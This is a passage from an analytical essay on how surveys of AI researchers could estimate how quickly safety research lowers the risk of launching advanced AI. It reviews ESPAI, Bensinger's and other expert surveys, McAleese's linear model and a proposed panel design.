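The first three ESPAI rounds span only seven years. A respondent who never gives an answer between 1% and 5% could have said 5% in all three while believing the danger was falling by 5% a year. The unchanged median is therefore weak evidence against a k of that size, even if respondents ignored future research.

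Rounding distorts the mean less than the median. Suppose the people who say 5% have real estimates spread evenly between 3% and 7.5%. After eight years with k at 2%, about one in nine of them will have dropped below 3% and switched to saying 1%, which lowers the mean. A commenter on the institute's tournament pointed out that rounding can also make a median look too precise. When many people give the same answer, the confidence interval around the median is narrow, however much everyone else disagrees.

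Even the mean can reveal only fairly large trends. Two means have to differ by about two standard errors before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The next table gives the smallest k that would produce a difference that large, assuming a starting mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 points, as in the broad version in 2023. For the panel, the correlation between each person's two answers is 0.8.

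| Respondents in each round | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 new people | 13.2% | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| 1,321 new people | 5.9% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| The same 300 people | 5.5% | 2.7% | 1.4% |

With k at exactly these values, surveyors would miss the trend about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. They would also have to ask the same question in every round. Switching from the control version to the broad one would lower the mean by 3.2 points, which is more than the smallest change detectable with 1,321 people in each round, 1.8 points.

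### When two surveys can be compared

A good rule is to compare two surveys only if a person whose beliefs had not changed would have given the same answer in both. That requires the same outcome, causes, assumptions and answer format, and similar preceding questions. An analyst also has to correct for any fixed end date, and the organisers have to recruit people in the same way.

Copying a question from another survey is not enough to make the answers comparable. Kestin and Soares adapted ESPAI's broad version for their Harvard audience and got much higher answers. They attribute the difference partly to the assumption they had added about AI companies, to offering ranges where ESPAI let people enter any number, and to AI's progress in the two years between the surveys.

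Surveyors who have good reason to change a question can keep the series going by showing the old wording to a random part of the new sample and calculating k from those answers alone. ESPAI's organisers did something similar in 2023, when they wanted to add work on biased AI models to the examples in their question about how much society should prioritise safety research. Some respondents saw the old list and others the new one. The answers hardly differed, and the organisers combined them. They could not combine answers to the broad and control versions of the extinction question, where the wording clearly matters, so anyone who extends those series should compare each version only with itself.

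## Asking directly what research or delay would change

The rate k comes from comparing an earlier launch with a later one. A surveyor could ask respondents to make that comparison directly instead of waiting years for a trend. Surveys of safety researchers in 2020 and 2021 came close to doing this. The answers give some idea of how much respondents thought research could achieve, but not how quickly.

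### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent a short survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, at organisations including MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. Forty-four of them (38%) replied. Bensinger asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" as a result of each of two failures:

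- "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" (the research question)
- "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" (the misalignment question)

A note explained that the research question compared our world with an otherwise similar one that put a huge effort into technical safety. Bensinger gave the example of ten thousand top researchers, running as simulated brains, who work together for 200 years of their own time well before advanced AI arrives. In effect, respondents estimated how much of the danger an enormous amount of research would remove.

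| Respondents | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Research | 20% | 30% |
| All | Misalignment | 30% | 40% |
| MIRI staff | Misalignment | 70% | 80% |
| OpenAI staff | Misalignment | 26% | 21% |
| No employer named | Misalignment | 35% | 45% |
| All who named an employer other than MIRI | Misalignment | 26% | 28% |

Only five respondents said they worked at MIRI. Without them the overall mean for misalignment would have been about 35%.

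Bensinger also used the survey to check the 2017 guess that at least 80% of safety researchers would give a probability above 10%. Of the 19 respondents from the five relevant organisations, 11 (58%) gave one that high on the question about research. Bensinger thought the shortfall partly reflected changes in the field, but also that the guess had probably been too confident.

### What the gap can mean

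The median answers were 30% for the risk from misaligned AI and 20% for the risk that vast research would remove. Subtracting the second from the first gives the risk that would remain, 10%, only if the second is part of the first, and many respondents did not treat it that way. At least five gave a higher figure for the research question than for the misalignment question. One of them reasoned that so large an effort might also fix failures of coordination between people, such as those that lead to nuclear war.

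Others saw a much larger gap. One respondent answered 20% and 90%, because technical research seemed necessary but far from sufficient. Another, who answered 26% and 66%, listed three ways research could fail to help: developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, safer AI might always be less capable and so lose out to competitors, or the problem might have no solution.

The imaginary research programme also made the answers harder to interpret. One respondent, who answered 15% and 30%, had assumed that the researchers would hand a blueprint to whoever built the AI, and that the builders might ignore it. If the researchers built the AI themselves, this person would have given about the same answer to both questions. Another pointed out that a civilisation willing to stop everything for such a programme would also be willing to accept less competitive AI, which would remove most of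 the risk. A commenter on *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a forum page where readers guessed the results beforehand, expected the ten thousand researchers to turn to moral philosophy and governance once they noticed that the biggest remaining problems weren't technical.

Even respondents who read both questions as Bensinger intended did not indicate how fast the research would reduce the risk. Suppose the programme cuts someone's estimate from 30% to 10%. If that reduction is spread evenly over 200 years, k is ln(3)/200, or 0.55% a year. If nearly all of it comes in the first 20 years, k is about 5.5% a year during those years. The person's two answers would be the same in both cases.

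The gap does bear on whether there is a level of risk that research can't get below, which a single k leaves out. Suppose 10 points of a 30% risk are permanent and the other 20 shrink by 10% a year. With a background hazard of 0.1%, the planner in Binder's model should wait about 31 years and launch at a risk of 10.9%. If all 30 points shrank at that rate, the planner should wait about 34 years and launch at a risk of 1%. The waiting times are nearly equal, but a government that insisted on 1% before any launch would never launch in the first case.

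### Taking the research away

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* describes an August 2020 survey of 75 safety and governance researchers, which included a question that is easier to turn into a rate. Respondents imagined a world in which AI safety and governance received no further money or work from people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality, three overlapping communities to which many safety researchers belong. Everything else important stayed the same. The median estimate for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 25% in that world, compared with 10% in the real one. The means were 32% and 23%.

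If the work lowers the risk by a steady proportion for n years before AI arrives, then

k ≈ ln(risk without the work / risk with it) / n

The organisers didn't ask for n, so the rate depends on a guess about the arrival date:

| Years of work before AI arrives | k from the medians | k from the means |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| 40 | 2.3% | 0.8% |

In Binder's model, with n at 20 and a starting risk of 20%, the planner would wait about 49 years if we use the medians and about 76 years if we use the means.

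This is probably the best evidence about k from any survey of safety researchers. Each respondent compared two worlds at the same moment, so the result can't be distorted by changes in who responded or by research they already expected. The two worlds also differed in the research itself, not in when AI arrives.

This rate is still not quite k. The question covered the loss of governance work as well as technical research, which makes the rate too high, but not the loss of work by people outside those communities, which makes it too low. Many respondents were also judging the value of work they did for a living. The answer options rose from 10% in steps of five percentage points, so anyone who thought losing the work would raise the risk from 10% to 12% had to pick 10% both times, which would imply that the work did not reduce the risk at all.

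### What pace researchers would prefer

In 2023 ESPAI's organisers asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so nobody had to worry about a careful developer falling behind a careless one. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum summary of the results, counts 675 answers:

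| Preferred pace | Share |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

In total, 38.4% wanted faster progress and 34.7% slower. The difference is only about one standard error, so the two groups may well be the same size.

A preference for slower progress gives at best a lower limit on k. In Binder's model, someone who puts the transition risk at 5% should want a delay only if k is more than 19 times the background hazard, d. If they care only about humanity's survival and set d at 0.1% a year, preferring a slower pace implies that they think k is above 1.9% a year. If they count ordinary deaths from old age and illness and set d at 2.5% a year, the same preference implies a k above 47.5% a year. Two researchers with identical beliefs about safety research could therefore give opposite answers,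 and ESPAI's organisers did not ask respondents to explain their choices.

A majority favored slowing or stopping in the newer survey that Sandle describes, but this result can't be compared directly with the 34.7% from 2023 because the surveys asked about different things. Even if support for slowing down has grown, people may want it because the danger seems greater, without expecting more from a year of research than they did before.

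*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, comes closer to explaining how extra time would be used. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They thought the world might need more time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The statement gives no estimate of how much a year spent on those tasks would reduce the risk. The signatories, who include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, would be good people to ask for one.

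### Risk at different arrival dates

Few forecasting questions ask for the risk at two AGI arrival dates, though that seems the obvious way to measure how the risk changes with delay. The 2022 tournament's follow-up assumed only that AGI would arrive by 2070, so it offers no second date to compare. The closest available comparison is between the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's rapid and slow scenarios, for which the experts' median risks of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 10% and 2%.

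Those scenarios fix what AI can do in 2030 and leave open when the slow world catches up. If the panelists imagined it reaching the same abilities in 2050, twenty years later, then

k ≈ ln(10/2) / 20 ≈ 8% a year

If they had 2070 in mind, k is 4%. They may also have thought such AI might not arrive this century. If they gave that a 50% chance, their 2% overall risk implies a 4% risk if such AI does arrive, and the twenty-year estimate of k drops from 8% to 4.6%.

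A worse problem is that worlds where AI arrives early and late differ in more than the amount of research. Suppose someone thinks safety research is useless, but that AI will be more dangerous if it comes in a sudden leap (15% risk) than if it comes gradually (5%). If AI arrives in 2030, they think there is a 90% chance that it came in a leap, so the risk is 14%. If it arrives in 2050, that chance is only 30%, so the risk is 8%. These two answers give a k of 2.8% a year. But this person would also say that if a treaty delayed AI from 2030 to 2050, the risk would still be 14%.

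The bias can also go the other way. By 2050 computers may be so cheap that many small groups could build advanced AI, including some with no safety staff. Someone who expects that might assign a higher risk to the later date even if they think research greatly reduces the risk.

To estimate k, a surveyor has to ask what would happen if people *made* AI arrive later. The panel's scenarios instead address what one should believe on learning that AI *will* arrive later.

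### McAleese's straight line

In a 2022 course project, McAleese tried to estimate how the risk from superintelligence would change with its launch date. McAleese put the risk from launching it that year at 50%. This was a rough guess between Ord's estimate of 10% for the century with a serious safety effort and a possible figure of 90% with no safety work at all. Each further year of research would then lower the risk by about one percentage point, so researchers would solve the problem in around fifty years.

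McAleese compared that one point with the risks of waiting. Natural disasters, nuclear war and climate change together added about 0.003% a year, some 300 times less. Other new technologies, mainly engineered pathogens, added about 8% over the century, or 0.08% a year if spread evenly. On these figures, delay would remove much more risk than it added, although McAleese doubted that delaying for hundreds of years would be wise.

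McAleese guessed that the risk would fall in a straight line. Research would get harder as people used up the easy ideas, McAleese thought, but a growing number of researchers, and AI systems more like the ones that mattered, would make up for it. Even if progress was uneven, its average rate would be linear. But any path from 50% to zero in fifty years averages one point a year, so the average doesn't show how much risk the next year would remove, which is what a planner needs to know.

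One reader objected that going from 50% to 49% was unlikely to take as long as going from 2% to 1%, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. The objection is a strong one. A steady fall of one point a year means a k that keeps rising:

| Risk reached | k at that point, per year |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |

If a fixed amount of research cuts the remaining risk by a given proportion, going from 2% to 1% takes ln(2)/ln(50/49), or about 34 times, as much research as going from 50% to 49%. Even exponential growth in research would not make the risk fall in a straight line, because research effort would have to grow by 2% a year at first and by 50% a year near the end. McAleese conceded in reply that diminishing returns might matter more than the model allowed.

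The shape of the decline in risk matters a great deal to a planner. With a background hazard of 0.1%, if the risk falls in a straight line, the best choice is to wait the full fifty years, which gives a 95% chance of success. If k is instead a constant 2%, the risk falls by almost the same amount in the first year, but the best wait is about 118 years and the chance of success is 85%. In that case, a planner who trusted the straight line and launched after fifty years would face a risk of 18% instead of the zero they expected.

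A few years of progress would hardly help to tell these curves apart. After ten years, the straight line is at 40% and the constant-rate curve is at 41%. They are clearly different only after forty years, at 10% and 22%, so forecasters would have to say now what they expect at distant dates.

### A better instrument

A direct survey would put the same questions to a fixed panel every year. Respondents would assume that a system able to transform the world is ready now, that an enforced agreement keeps everyone from launching it until a stated date, and that safety funding stays at a stated level until then. They would give R(T), the risk of the launch itself, for each combination of date and funding level. The table shows what one person might answer in 2027.

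| Safety research after 2027 | Launch in 2027 | Launch in 2037 | Launch in 2057 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% | 15% |
| Present level | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| Three times present level | 20% | 9% | 5% |

The top row captures whatever waiting does by itself, for instance by giving governments time to write laws. It lowers the risk by 1.6% a year up to 2037. At the present level of research the total fall is 5.1% a year, so research accounts for the other 3.5%, and that is k. Tripling the funding raises k to 6.4%, less than twice as much. Between 2037 and 2057, k at present funding drops to 1.4%, so this person expects strong diminishing returns. (A planner deciding whether to wait would want the full 5.1%, since waiting brings both benefits. Someone deciding how much to spend on research would want the 3.5%.)

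The surveyor should also state whether researchers can study the finished system during the delay, because Bostrom, for one, assumes that research goes far faster once they can.

Repeating the survey would add a further comparison. In 2028 panelists would estimate the risk of a launch that year and, in hindsight, the risk of a launch in 2027. Suppose the person above has seen alarming evidence and answers 24% for 2028 and 26% for 2027. Their estimate for an immediate launch has risen from 20% to 24%, which gives a k of −18%. Their two answers from 2028 give a k of ln(26/24), or 8%. The trend gives a negative k because they now think the problem is harder than they did before, even though they believe a year of research reduced the risk.

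Each panelist would choose a reason for every change in their estimate from a list, with space to explain. The list would separate new safety results from news about capabilities, laws or competition, and from a different reading of the question. The organisers should require reasons from everyone, because comments were optional in Bensinger's survey and the people who gave high probabilities wrote more of them. Murphy and colleagues set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel partly to find out why experts believe what they do, so a suitable panel already exists.

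Answers should be confidential, with a code to link each person's answers across rounds. One participant in the August 2020 survey later said they had felt uneasy about giving 65% where respected colleagues would probably give 10%, even though the survey seemed anonymous.

The organisers would have to test the questions first. In a similar exercise, ESPAI asks respondents to imagine that only half as much computing progress, funding or researcher effort had gone into AI over the past decade, and to estimate how much progress would have been lost. Grace and colleagues received far more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspect that some people misunderstood. Respondents could easily misunderstand questions about half the safety research, or none, in the same way. Giving seven numbers a year is also a lot of work, and busy people might fill in the table with whatever smooth pattern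 came to mind.

### Nobody can check the answers

Careful design would make the answers clearer, but it wouldn't show that they are right. Grace and colleagues note that AI researchers have no known special skill at forecasting, and that experts in other subjects have often forecast poorly. Forecasters normally measure their accuracy by comparing many predictions with what happened, but here at most one launch date and one level of funding will ever occur, with one outcome.

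The outcome of the actual launch would provide very little evidence about whose estimate was right. Suppose one panelist puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and another at 20%, and an observer considers them equally credible. If the launch goes well, the observer should raise the chance that the first panelist was right from 50% to just 54%. If it goes badly, the observer may not survive to learn from it.

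Organisers can score panelists on how well they predict one another's answers, but those scores measure knowledge of the panel. It is easy to mistake a prediction of the panel's answers for a probability of the event itself. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of members would say in 2030 that AI had followed a rapid-progress scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a probability of rapid progress, but corrected the wording after critics objected.

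Short-range questions would help somewhat. Panelists could predict whether a monitoring method will still work on next year's models, and organisers could give more weight to the panelists who predict well. But k depends on the difference between two launches of the same technology, at most one of which will happen.
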